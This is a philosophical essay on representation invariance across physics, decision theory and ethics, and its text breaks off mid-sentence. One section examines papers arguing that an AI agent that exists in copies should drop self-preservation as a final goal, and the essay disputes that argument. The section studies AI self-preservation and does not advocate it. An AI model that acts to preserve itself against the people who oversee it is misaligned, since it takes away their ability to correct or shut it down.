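In 1917 the physicist Erich Kretschmann argued that Einstein had misunderstood his own achievement. Kretschmann accepted that physical content consists of coincidences. But if that is true of every theory of space and time, then with enough mathematical skill we should be able to write any of them in a generally covariant form. Requiring general covariance would therefore rule out no theory.

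We can do this for the rolling ball by writing its law as

d²x/dt² + Γ = 0,

where Γ is 0 in coordinates fixed to the track and a in coordinates fixed to the train. The equation now has the same form in both, although we have discovered nothing about balls. The original equation relied on our choosing unaccelerated coordinates, and the information about which ones those are is now in Γ.

Special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, which leaves out gravity, can be rewritten in the same way. Its usual form needs special coordinates in which freely moving bodies obey equations like the first one for the ball. The covariant form works in any coordinates, but it adds a set of coefficients describing the geometry of space and time, a condition that this geometry is flat, and correction terms that serve the same purpose as Γ. Norton shows how far such freedom goes by producing the formula E =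 mc² within Newton's mechanics. The kinetic energy of a body of mass m and velocity v is ½mv². If we define E as twice the kinetic energy and rename the velocity c, we get E = mc², but without its usual meaning.

According to *Interpreting solutions with nontrivial Killing groups in general relativity* (2010), Einstein soon accepted that Kretschmann's objection was valid in principle. Norton thinks it succeeds because Kretschmann lets us freely add new quantities and reinterpret old ones. Once we fix a theory's equations and what their terms refer to, general covariance does express something about the theory, as the hole argument shows for general relativity. Physicists have also tried to give content to the demand for general covariance by limiting the allowed reformulations, for instance by requiring simplicity or restricting extra variables.

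*On the action principle as a guide to substantive general covariance* (2025) describes a prominent proposal by James Anderson. He distinguished a theory's *covariance group*, which contains all the transformations that preserve the form of its equations, from its *invariance group*, which contains only those that also leave the theory's "absolute objects" unchanged. An absolute object is a piece of fixed background structure, such as the flat geometry of special relativity. Rewriting special relativity enlarges its covariance group, but its invariance group stays small because the flat geometry remains. Anderson thought that general relativity was distinctive because it had no such background. Physicists still disagree about what should count as an absolute object. For example, *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection* (2009) finds that a quantity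 in general relativity that measures volume qualifies as absolute.

### How to make any preference invariant

Kretschmann's objection applies to preferences with little change. Suppose a walker likes mountain huts with even numbers on her map, so she values a night in hut 2 at 10 and a night in hut 3 at 0. A new edition of the map renumbers them 7 and 8. If she now wants to sleep in hut 8, formerly hut 3, she has followed the numeral and broken the transport condition, like the carpenter who wanted a shelf 6 metres long.

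But she can keep her odd taste and still obey the condition if she values hut 7 at 10 because it had an even number in the old edition, and adjusts correspondingly whenever the map changes again. The old numbering then plays the role of Γ. She carries it from one set of labels to the next as an extra quantity, and it keeps her preferences the same in all of them.

To criticise her, we have to claim that a hut's number in the old edition is not worth caring about. Suppose we allow her to care only about a hut's location, beds and view. She must then value two huts equally if they are alike in all these respects, so her taste for even numbers fails the test. This result depends on our choice of which features to permit. Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes needs a similar judgement about which differences can justify a preference.

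Anderson's distinction also helps to describe ordinary preferences, such as Clara's partiality for Ann, which satisfies transport but not symmetry. If Clara is indifferent between other people, her preferences are symmetric under swaps such as exchanging Bob with a stranger, but not under swaps that involve Ann. Ann has a fixed place in Clara's values, much as flat geometry has a fixed place in special relativity. An opponent of partiality has to argue that no person should have such a place.

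### A bet on two worlds

Refinement causes trouble within physics too, and there the participants disagree about whether a difference is real. The dispute concerns quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light. Before a measurement, a particle can be in a combination of states written

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩,

where "up" and "down" are the two possible results and a and b are numbers called *amplitudes*. By the *Born rule*, the probability of "up" is the squared size of a, and the probability of "down" is the squared size of b.

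According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both results occur. The world divides into branches, each containing a copy of the experimenter who sees one result. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that this is the only way to make sense of quantum mechanics as physicists now use it, though he acknowledges that this is controversial. If he is right, both results are certain to happen, and it is unclear what a probability of 0.9 could mean.

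One answer would be to count branches and treat them alike. Suppose an agent accepts a bet that pays 10 units of utility for "up" and 0 for "down", and each result has a squared amplitude of 0.5. After an "up" result, a machine may measure a second particle without affecting anyone's winnings.

| | Branches and payoffs | Squared amplitudes | Value by counting | Value by squared amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
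| No second measurement | up: 10; down: 0 | 0.5; 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second measurement after "up" | up, then up: 10; up, then down: 10; down: 0 | 0.25; 0.25; 0.5 | 6.67 | 5 |

An agent who counts branches prefers a sure 6 to the bet if the machine is off, but prefers the bet if it is on. The same reversal happened to the hiker who took the plain mean of different kinds of rain. The squared amplitudes act like the hiker's probabilities, in that the 0.5 for "up" divides into two parts that still add up to 0.5.

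### Wallace's case against counting

In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) uses this example to argue that counting branches is irrational. The copy who has already won 10 doesn't care whether the machine measures another particle. Wallace calls this attitude *branching indifference*. He also requires *diachronic consistency*, which rules out conflicts between an agent and her future selves. If none of her later copies cares about the second measurement, she shouldn't care about it beforehand. Yet an agent who counts branches would give up to 1.67 units to have the machine switched on.

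His other argument is that there is no definite number of branches. Branches form through *decoherence*, in which a system's contact with its surroundings stops its different states from interfering with each other. The process is continuous, and physics doesn't specify how finely to divide the result. Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, points out that a slight change in the states used to define branches can greatly alter how many of them contain a given result, while hardly affecting their total squared amplitude. The two branches in the first row of the table are a simplification, because a real measurement would produce a huge and indefinite number for each result.

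Wallace concludes that a preference for more branches is based on an artefact of the model. He holds that a rational agent must be indifferent between "the same state of affairs differently defined". This requirement is representation invariance applied to quantum states.

This principle covers less than branching indifference does. Dividing one quantum state into a hundred branches or ten thousand is a passive change, and an agent who valued the state differently each time would be responding to our description of it. Switching on the machine is an active change. It produces a second result and a different quantum state, so the rule of one value for one situation doesn't determine how the agent should value it. Wallace argues for indifference in this case on practical grounds. He says that branching happens everywhere, all the time, and nobody can control it, so an agent who cared about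 it would have no strategy she could carry out.

Wallace also needs branching indifference to derive the Born rule. Suppose "up" has a squared amplitude of 2/3 and brings a reward. Branching indifference means the agent doesn't care whether an extra measurement divides the "up" branch into two equal parts. After that measurement, there are three branches with squared amplitudes of 1/3, and two of them contain the reward. Wallace argues that it can't matter which two, because once the agent's copies erase their records of the results, exchanging the rewards between branches leads to the same quantum state. The agent must therefore bet as if "up" had probability 2/3.

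In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, Mallah (2008) objects that an earlier version of the proof assumes what amounts to the Born rule, namely that events with equal squared amplitudes are equally likely. The 2009 version derives that claim from other axioms, so the proof now depends more on whether reason requires branching indifference.

### Replies from the critics

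Some critics try to save branch counting. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, agrees that the simplest counting rule is inconsistent, since it gives "up" a probability of 1/2 after the first measurement and 2/3 after the second. He proposes that an agent should count the branches that exist when she looks at the result. If she looks straight after the first measurement, "up" gets 1/2, and she can update in the ordinary way afterwards. If she doesn't look until after the second, "up" gets 2/3.

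Khawaja defends the rule by its accuracy. An agent's error in a branch depends on the squared distance between her probability and the truth there. If she gives "up" a probability p, and the error in each of the three branches counts equally, her total error is proportional to

2(1 − p)² + p²,

which is smallest when p is 2/3. But if we weight the errors by squared amplitude, the best value is 1/2. The argument therefore appeals mainly to people who already think that branches count equally. Under Khawaja's rule, the pointless measurement still raises the bet's value to 6.67 for an agent with her eyes shut. He accepts this dependence on when she looks, because we can only test a theory when we observe something.

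Other critics treat the lack of a definite branch count as a problem for the many-worlds interpretation itself. Rae (2008), in *Everett and the Born Rule*, argues that if all branches are equally real, they should have equal weight. If their number is too complex and unstable to yield predictions, Rae argues, the theory has failed, and its supporters aren't entitled to switch to another rule. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, show that equal weighting causes a problem even when the count is well defined. Giving every copy of an experimenter equal probability would make the probability of "down" 1/3 in the example above, where textbook quantum mechanics gives 1/2. The experiments that support quantum mechanics would then refute many worlds.

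Rae's argument has force against someone who accepts equal weights and then drops them when they become inconvenient, but Wallace never accepts them. In his view, a branch is a pattern in the quantum state, and the state determines the branches' amplitudes but not their number. Rae and Wallace disagree about whether an agent should care equally about each branch just because it exists, and anyone who calls the number of branches a label has already assumed Wallace's answer.

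In *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Saunders (2022) tries to reconcile branch-counting with the Born rule. He objects that the old count hardly depends on the quantum state. It gives "down" the same share whether its squared amplitude is a half or one in a trillion, and that share drops abruptly to zero when the amplitude reaches zero. Saunders instead divides the state into branches of equal amplitude, as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann divided the possible states of a gas into cells of equal volume. If "up" has a squared amplitude of 0.9 and "down" 0.1, and each branch has 0.001, there are 900 branches with "up" and 100 with "down". If each branch has 0.0001 instead, there are 9,000 and 1,000. The number of branches depends on the size chosen for them, but the ratio stays nine to one, even after a second measurement following "up".

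This account makes branching indifference easier to accept. The extra measurement sorts the same 900 branches into more groups that look different, and if every branch carries the same reward, it is hard to see why the sorting should matter. Saunders grants some merit to the objection that he assumes what he wants to prove when he treats branches of equal amplitude as equally probable. He replies that amplitude determines the structure of the quantum state, including how it branches, and that Wallace's argument from exchanging rewards supports treating such branches as equally probable.

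### Caring about the branches themselves

An agent might also care about branching for its own sake. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that if many worlds exist, a rational agent may have preferences about something new, the overall pattern of branches, as well as about what happens inside each one. For instance, she may refuse to let one copy suffer so that the others can prosper, as a just ruler would refuse to sacrifice one subject for the rest.

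Wallace replies that such an agent can usually express her concern by giving suffering a very low utility while still following the Born rule. If she refuses to allow suffering on any branch, however small its amplitude, she violates his continuity axiom, which says that sufficiently small changes in two acts can't reverse a preference between them.

Wallace responds similarly to a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A student prefers physics to history but would like one copy of herself to study each. Wallace says that "history, after a process that sent another copy to physics" can count as a different reward from plain history. This makes her preferences consistent, much as Maurice's reply did for his. But if the agent may include the other branches in her reward, she may sometimes have a reason to care whether the world splits. Branching indifference would then apply only to splits that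 leave every such reward unchanged, and Wallace and Price could disagree about which splits those are. Wallace admits that decision theory couldn't be applied if every reward depended closely on how it came about.

The philosopher David Albert suggested, as a joke, that an agent should multiply each branch's squared amplitude by her body mass in it, since there is more of her in the branches where she is fatter. Her mass is a physical quantity that stays the same under any change of labels, so invariance can't rule out Albert's rule. Wallace has to reject it on other grounds, namely that it violates diachronic consistency. The agent wants her copies on the good branches to gain weight and those on the bad branches to lose it, but the copies themselves don't care.

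The comparison with physics thus supports a ban on valuing labels, such as the numeral on a hut or the number of pieces into which someone has chosen to divide a quantum state, but we can't use it to decide which differences are only labels. Physicists judged the hole argument by asking what they could observe and what the laws determined. An agent's values can depend on more than that, because two situations that obey the same laws equally well may still differ in something she has reason to care about.

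## Whether names and the word "I" may matter to what an agent values

People use words such as "I", "here" and "now" to say that they want their own pain to stop and their own plans to succeed. Philosophers call these words *indexicals* because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. If "I" is only a label, like the point from which a surveyor starts measuring, then a ban on valuing labels would also forbid people to care about themselves for their own sake. *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, self-published by David McFadzean in December 2025, argues for this conclusion. It treats self-interest as a mistake about meaning, without claiming that it is immoral.

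### One survivor

The paper considers an agent that may exist in several copies, as a computer program can. Two of the copies, A₁ and A₂, are alike in every respect that the agent can describe without indexicals, and one of the two will be deleted. The agent wants to survive, so it values a history of the world at 1 if "I" survive in it and at 0 otherwise. A history in which A₁ survives is therefore worth 1 if "I" refers to A₁ and 0 if "I" refers to A₂. According to the paper, both ways of assigning "I" are equally accurate, so the value changes although no physical fact does.

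The formal argument uses only relabellings π that leave the model's structure and its non-indexical predictions unchanged. Its postulate is that a coherent agent that can reflect on its own model must not give two descriptions different values solely because such a relabelling separates them. In symbols,

V(h) = V(π·h)

for every history h, where π·h is the history after the relabelling.

Now let π swap the two copies, and let h be a history in which A₁ survives and A₂ doesn't. An agent that favours A₁ as "me" gives h the value 1. In π·h, A₂ survives and A₁ doesn't, so the agent gives it 0. According to the paper, h and π·h correspond to the same physical world, so this agent violates the postulate.

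The agent could pick one copy as "me", either arbitrarily or at random, but the paper argues that only removing "me" from its final goals would make it more coherent. It could still protect itself as a means to something else, and it would not have to become an altruist. *From Parfit to Invariance* notes that an agent that cares only about paperclips satisfies the condition. The same post concludes that nobody can make AI systems safe by appealing to their self-interest.

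### What happens when the names change

The argument runs together several changes, which we can separate in a table of the agent's values.

| | A₁ survives | A₂ survives |
|---|---|---|
| "I" refers to A₁ | 1 | 0 |
| "I" refers to A₂ | 0 | 1 |

The informal example keeps the history fixed and changes what "I" refers to, which moves us down a column. The proof keeps "I" attached to A₁ and changes who survives, which moves us along a row. Exchanging the names "A₁" and "A₂" moves us diagonally, from 1 to 1, because the survivor and the copy that "I" refers to both get new names.

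To write this down, we need a value function V(h, x), where x is the copy that the agent is. For an agent that wants to survive, V(h, x) is 1 if x survives in h and 0 if it doesn't. Then

V(π·h, π(x)) = V(h, x)

holds for every swap. This is the transport condition, and a self-interested agent satisfies it. V(h) = V(π·h) is the symmetry condition, which Clara also violated when she preferred Ann to stay dry. The postulate sounds plausible because it seems to concern a passive change of names, but the proof applies it to an active change in who survives.

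*Kernel Formal Properties* (McFadzean, 2025), another paper in the series, comes closer to the transport condition. It requires an action to keep its value when we apply a swap to both the agent's model and the interpretation that links its goals to things in the world. An agent that wants to survive passes if the interpretation covers "me". Yet the paper lists having self-preservation as a final goal among the signs of failure. It also describes a test in which one duplicates an agent, swaps "me" and "other", and checks that its values stay the same. An agent that wants to survive fails this test if the tester changes only what "me" refers to, but passes if the tester also changes the names in the history to match.

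### The premise that would close the gap

One could rescue the proof by claiming that h and π·h are the same situation, as physicists usually say about the two solutions in the hole argument. If the copies and their surroundings are exactly alike, perhaps the world in which A₁ survives and the world in which A₂ survives are the same world, in which one of two copies survives. That world should then have one value as a whole. But each copy can still meaningfully hope to be the survivor, even if the two worlds are the same.

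The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that an agent may value only whole histories and never its own position in one. *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* assumes this when it makes V depend on h alone. It also judges a model's accuracy only by its non-indexical predictions. Suppose one of two copies predicts "the door in front of me will open", and the other copy's door opens instead. The first copy has made a mistake, but this standard doesn't count it.

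*Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* (McFadzean, 2025) comes close to stating the premise. Its rules for carrying meanings into a more detailed world model ban *rigid designators*, terms that refer to the same object in every possible world. They also ban basic terms whose meaning the agent simply asserts. If "me" is such a term, the agent must give it up. But under the same rules, a symbol should keep referring to the refined counterpart of what it referred to before, if there is one, so "me" could usually carry over.

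An engineer might choose to build an agent whose values depend only on whole histories. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a proposed theory of artificial agents, an agent evaluates the world without giving its own position a special role. Choosing such a design wouldn't show that an agent with other values contradicts itself.

### Continuity and origin

A defender of self-interest might replace "me" with some objective feature that only one individual has. McFadzean (2025), in *Against the Recovery of Egoism*, replies to several such attempts. One appeals to causal continuity: my future self is whoever continues the process that is now me. Suppose agent A divides into B and C, who both continue A's process. Continuity then gives A no reason to favour B over C.

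This is right, and it builds on Derek Parfit's argument that psychological continuity can divide, and that identity therefore can't be what matters in survival. But A could care equally about B and C and not at all about anyone else's continuations. Swapping B with C would then leave A's values unchanged, as the symmetry condition requires. McFadzean says that an agent that spreads value over several instances has already abandoned egoism. That seems to be a question of definition, since most people would call an agent selfish if it would sacrifice a thousand strangers to keep B and C running.

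Another attempt gives special status to the original. McFadzean answers that where there are simulations or resets, two histories can make the same predictions but differ on which instance came first. But we often know which came first. If a machine scans a person on Monday and prints a copy on Tuesday, only the original existed on Sunday. That is a non-indexical difference, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. And two histories that predict the same future observations may still differ about the past, so choosing between them needn't be arbitrary in the way a choice of coordinates is.

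McFadzean's general response is that a coherent agent has to allow for any symmetry that is possible under its best model. An agent can do this and keep its preference, for example by favouring the original whenever there is one and treating the copies alike when nothing distinguishes them. He calls values of this kind brittle because they depend on contingent facts, but most attachments do too. Clara might not have cared about Ann if they had gone to different schools.

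He also rejects valuing whatever is near the agent, arguing that the laws of physics are the same everywhere. But as with the stove in the hut, symmetrical laws don't make every place equally good for someone. A hiker who wants food "here" wants it within reach of her hands, and she will still want that if the map's grid changes.

### Knowing everything except who you are

A rival account of "I" starts from the fact that people may not know who or where they are. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with a torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

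We can't explain this by replacing "I" with his name. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have made him look in his cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Replacing "I" with a longer description doesn't help either. Suppose he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, forgetting that he had shaved and gone to another shop. He would still have been right that he himself was making a mess, even though his belief about the bearded philosopher was false.

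Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They would mark the same sentences in it as true, but they disagree about where they are. A world model without indexicals is like the guidebook, in that someone who has nothing else can't use it to get home.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives an extreme case in which two gods inhabit the same world and know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one found out, he would know more than before, although he already knew every true proposition about the world.

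Lewis concludes that the objects of belief are properties rather than propositions, and he treats properties as sets of possible individuals. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. His account therefore covers everything the propositional account did, and also covers properties that only some inhabitants of a world have, such as living on the tallest mountain. Turner (2009) explains in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that the account treats desires, hopes and fears in the same way. We can picture the object of a desire as a set of worlds, each with one position marked "you are here".

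Suppose both gods know that an earthquake will flatten the tallest mountain and kill whoever lives there. Each hopes that he lives on the other mountain. In the notation above, they know h but not x, and V(h, x) represents what they hope for. Changing x is not a redescription, because a god can be right or wrong about x. McFadzean's copies are in a worse position than the gods, since no description could tell them apart until one is deleted, but each can still understand what it would be to be the survivor.

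The same approach helps with "now". The agent with seven days of envelopes had trouble with the claim "the money is in envelope 1 today". For Lewis, an agent that believes this claim ascribes to itself the property of being located on a day when the money is in envelope 1. His account specifies what the belief is about, but the agent still needs a way to divide its probability among the days.

Perry prefers to separate what someone believes from the mental state in which he believes it, and he places the role of "I" in the state. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he still maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he intended. Lewis's version fits representation invariance more neatly because it gives the beliefs "I am making a mess" and "John Perry is making a mess" different objects, so a person who responds differently to them isn't giving two values to one thing.

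### Is there a reason to care about oneself?

Lewis's account shows how a self-interested preference can be consistent, but not that anyone has a reason for it. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues that nobody has such a reason just because she is herself. In *Self Matters*, Guillot and O'Brien (2023) set out his argument and reply to it.

Their example is a drug trial in which one of ten participants received the real drug and will probably be paralysed as a result. A participant who hears this feels sorry for that person. If she then learns that she took the drug herself, she feels dread.

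Setiya thinks that thinking of someone as "I" means knowing her directly, without inference or testimony. He asks why that should be a reason to care about her more. Her humanity is a reason to care about her, but every participant is human. She also carries out her own decisions, but he argues that this makes her valuable to herself only as a tool. He explains her dread by self-love, which, like love for anyone else, is permissible but not required. Guillot and O'Brien object that even a person with no love for herself would react differently on learning that she was the one.

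Guillot and O'Brien also deny that people relate to themselves as tools. A woman who uses her good hand to move her paralysed hand across a keyboard is using the paralysed hand as an instrument, but she uses no such instrument when she types normally. She also decides which ends are worth pursuing, and they argue that she can't value anything without valuing the one who makes that judgement. They say it would be absurd for an Olympic winner to treasure her medal if she had no faith in the judges.

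I find it a rather large step from trusting one's own judgement to dreading one's own paralysis. Guillot and O'Brien grant that their argument doesn't show that a person's own well-being matters more than other people's. But this kind of dispute could settle whether self-concern is reasonable. Setiya asks what the relation we express with "I" could contribute as a reason, and his challenge is just as strong if "I" refers to exactly one individual and survives every relabelling.

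### Acting without "I"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action requires indexical thoughts. In their main example, someone is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. The usual explanation cites his belief "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever think a complete explanation can leave that belief out (*Action Without the First Person Perspective*, 2017). On their account, François ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot and that ducking will save François, and because he wants François not to be shot.

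To explain why this doesn't make everyone else duck, they suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and acts when it notices that an intention matches one of them. Only François's inventory contains "François ducks". They offer this as one way action could work, without claiming that people work this way. A helpful god who pushed François under the table whenever he had the right beliefs and desires would work equally well.

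The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* reviews the replies. Bermúdez points out that François could have all these beliefs and desires and still stay where he is because he thinks he is someone else. Cappelen and Dever's defenders can answer that a mistake about one's identity may be just another thing that stops people from acting, like paralysis. Stephan Torre imagines a bystander, Anais, who doesn't know that she has a magical power to perform the action "François ducks". The action is in her inventory, but she won't perform it. This suggests that an agent also has to believe that the action is one of *its own*, and that belief is indexical.

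Ruth Millikan suggests a way around this. An agent might have an inner name for the person whose body it knows how to move directly. The name would refer to the same person wherever it occurred, so it wouldn't be an indexical, even if the agent expressed it aloud as "I".

Who is right matters little to the dispute about values. If Cappelen and Dever are right, an agent can replace "I" in its desires with a name. But François would still be partial, because he would still want François in particular to be safe. An opponent would then have to explain what is wrong with caring about a named individual.

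### Worlds that differ only in who is who

Osherson and Weinstein (2018), in *Quantified preference logic*, define a condition that rules out caring about individuals in this way. Their models contain a set of objects and a set of possible worlds, and each world specifies which objects fall under each predicate. Two worlds are *isomorphic* if permuting the objects turns one into the other. A model is *utility-invariant* if isomorphic worlds have the same utility, whichever reasons for preference we consider. They briefly motivate the condition by remarking that rational agents might be unable to tell isomorphic worlds apart. They also prove that the condition affects the logic when the vocabulary is finite and there are at least two sets of reasons, because some formula is then true throughout all utility-invariant models but not throughout all models.

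What the condition forbids depends on the vocabulary. If the only predicates are "dry" and "wet", then the worlds "Ann dry, Bob wet" and "Bob dry, Ann wet" are isomorphic, and the condition forbids Clara to prefer one to the other. If we add the predicate "is Clara's friend", which is true only of Ann, the worlds are no longer isomorphic, because Clara's friend is dry in the first and wet in the second. Clara may then prefer the first, as long as she would feel the same about anyone else who was her friend.

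One of Osherson and Weinstein's examples shows how restrictive a small vocabulary can be. A materialistic speaker thinks it is better for him alone to find a ton of gold than for everyone to find one, but he doesn't think this when the lone finder is a stranger. If the only predicate is "finds gold", the world where only he finds it and the world where only the stranger does are isomorphic, so his preferences violate utility-invariance.

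We could protect any attachment from the condition by adding a predicate such as "is Ann". Every permutation that preserves this predicate maps Ann to herself, so the condition no longer limits what Clara may feel about her. The walker protected her taste for even-numbered huts in much the same way.

### Every second person and every fourth

Utility-invariance has another drawback when there are infinitely many people. Two example worlds contain the same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first, called Half, every second person has a well-being of 1 and the rest have 0. In the second, called Quarter, only every fourth person has 1 and the rest have 0.

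| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

Half is better than Quarter for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody. Under the *Pareto principle*, a world that is better for some people and worse for none is better overall. But a permutation turns Half into Quarter. It sends each even number 2n to 4n, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7, …, in order, to the numbers that aren't multiples of four, 1, 2, 3, 5, …. If the vocabulary describes only well-being, the two worlds are isomorphic and must have the same utility.

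This can't happen in a finite population, because rearranging people never changes how many of them are happy. In an infinite population, the conflict can involve everyone. Suppose there is one person for each integer, including the negative ones, and person n has well-being n in one world and n + 1 in another. Everyone is better off in the second world, but the two worlds differ only in who has which level of well-being.

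Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero defended a principle like utility-invariance in 2000 and gave up Pareto for such cases. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne replied in *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004) that we should keep Pareto. They questioned the case against it and combined it with other principles to get a general rule for ranking infinite worlds. They compare two worlds by what each person gains or loses. If we move from Quarter to Half, infinitely many people gain and no one loses, so Half is better.

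This approach uses identity to match each person in one world with the same person in the other, without favouring anyone. Amanda Askell makes that idea precise in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018). She keeps Pareto but replaces the demand that isomorphic worlds be equally good with a condition on pairs of worlds. If one world is at least as good as another, the same must hold for any qualitatively identical pair. For example, if we permute the people in both worlds in the same way, the worlds' ranking should stay the same.

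Clara violates this weaker condition too. She ranks "Ann dry, Bob wet" above "Bob dry, Ann wet", and swapping Ann and Bob turns each world into the other. But someone who prefers Half to Quarter can satisfy the condition. The permutation that turns Half into Quarter also turns Quarter into a world where every eighth person is happy, and that world into one where every sixteenth person is. Someone can prefer each world to the next without contradiction because the sequence never returns to Half.

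Askell proves that keeping Pareto in this way leaves a great many infinite worlds incomparable. For example, suppose that in a world called Third, every third person has a well-being of 1 and the rest have 0. Infinitely many people are happy in both Third and Quarter, infinitely many only in Quarter, infinitely many only in Third, and infinitely many in neither. This remains true if we swap the two worlds, so some permutation turns the pair "Quarter, Third" into "Third, Quarter". So if either world is at least as good as the other, they are equally good.

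The same four groups are infinite when we compare Half with Third, so a permutation also turns "Quarter, Third" into "Half, Third". If Quarter and Third are equally good, so are Half and Third. By transitivity, Half and Quarter would then be equally good, which contradicts Pareto. So neither Quarter nor Third is better, and they aren't equally good either. The proof resembles Gustafsson's argument about the three hut tickets, and giving up completeness again avoids the contradiction.

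It seems odd to have no preference here, since a third is more than a quarter. If the people live along a road in numerical order, any long stretch of it contains more happy people in Third than in Quarter. We could count that order as part of the situation, and then a permutation that scrambles it would no longer produce a qualitatively identical world. But because people can move, ranking worlds by the density of happy people along the road can conflict with Pareto. Suppose we rearrange everyone in Quarter so that the happy people occupy three places out of every four, while everyone in Half stays where they were. Quarter now has more happy people on every long stretch of road, so a ranking by density would put it first. Pareto would still put Half first, because Half is better for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody.

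## When a finer model brings new possibilities to light

Anyone comparing the infinite worlds had a complete list of people, so they could consider every rearrangement in advance. Most people make decisions without a complete list of the possibilities. When someone refines her model of the world, she may also think of a possibility that had never occurred to her, and then it is hard to tell whether the new description or the new possibility changed her preferences. Philosophers and economists use the term *awareness growth* for coming to consider possibilities that one's earlier model left out or did not distinguish.

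A hiker's model can change in several ways. She may split rain into light and heavy rain, which she could always have told apart. She may notice that a night in a mountain hut can be quiet or noisy, which she had never thought about. Or she may learn of something that fell outside her old model altogether, such as an animal she had never heard of.

Only the split into light and heavy rain is a pure redescription. The hiker understood both kinds of rain when she gave rain a value of 4, so we can require that rain keep this value and that her plans stay the same. But she had no earlier opinion about noise for her new ones to match. The unknown animal raises a further difficulty, because her old probabilities already added up to 1 without it.

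### A third animal

One night the hiker hears something knock over the bin outside her hut. She gives a probability of 0.75 to a fox and 0.25 to a badger, odds of 3 to 1. Then she reads about pine martens in a wildlife guide and realises it could have been one of those. She can't use conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, to work out what to think now, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities she already had. Pettigrew remarks in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to respond to awareness growth like hers.

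The best-known proposal comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed:

P'(fox) / P'(badger) = P(fox) / P(badger) = 3.

If she gives martens a probability of 0.2, the fox and the badger share the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 1, so they get 0.6 and 0.2. If she later rules out martens, conditioning returns their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which is why the approach is called "reverse Bayesianism".

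The table gives the value of some options in units of utility.

| Option | Fox | Badger | Marten | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the fox | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 6 |
| A sure 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ticket on the fox, with 7 for a marten | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

Before she reads the guide, she prefers the ticket on the fox to a sure 7. Afterwards she prefers the sure 7, as she would whenever she gave martens a probability above about 0.07. Karni and Vierø allow this reversal because their axiom of *awareness consistency* covers only pairs of options that give the same result in the new states, and these two pay different amounts if the animal was a marten. The ticket in the last row pays 7 for a marten, as the sure 7 does, so the axiom requires her to still prefer that ticket to the sure 7.

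Another axiom, *invariant risk preferences*, concerns gambles with stated probabilities and familiar prizes. If she used to prefer a sure 7 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, she must still prefer it. So old prizes keep their utilities, and she only has to assign utilities to any new ones.

The axioms don't determine how probable a marten is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's prior probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the hiker's choice between the plain ticket and the sure 7 still depends on a probability that her old model can't supply.

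### New consequences and new options

For Karni and Vierø, a state specifies what each available option would lead to, so discovering a new consequence creates new states. Two options with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, including the original four. One of their examples is the arrival of syphilis in Europe after the voyages to the New World, which gave sex a consequence that Europeans had never considered.

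A new option, by contrast, splits each old state according to what that option would lead to. If there are two consequences, adding a third option splits each of the 2² = 4 old states in two, giving 2³ = 8. Enrico Fermi's discovery of the nuclear chain reaction added an option, because it offered a new way to produce familiar things such as electricity and explosions.

Here Karni and Vierø require any two old states to keep their relative probability after the split. Since the split states still cover every case, the probabilities themselves stay the same. Her utilities also stay the same, so the agent ranks all her old bets as before.

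In later work, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow the discovery of a consequence to rule out some states the agent had thought possible.

### When utilities may change

Karni and Vierø's agent can discover new outcomes but can't divide an existing one into finer ones. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, lets both states and outcomes become more numerous or more detailed. His example is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island. The planner's list of states is incomplete if he hasn't thought of a tsunami, and coarse if he has thought of one but not of the direction it might come from. A list of outcomes can be incomplete or coarse in the same way.

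In each model, the agent ranks acts, and each act assigns one of the model's outcomes to each of its states. Some of Dietrich's axioms apply within a single model. The ranking is complete and transitive, the agent isn't indifferent between all acts, and her ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the event in which she gets them. The other axioms connect the models:

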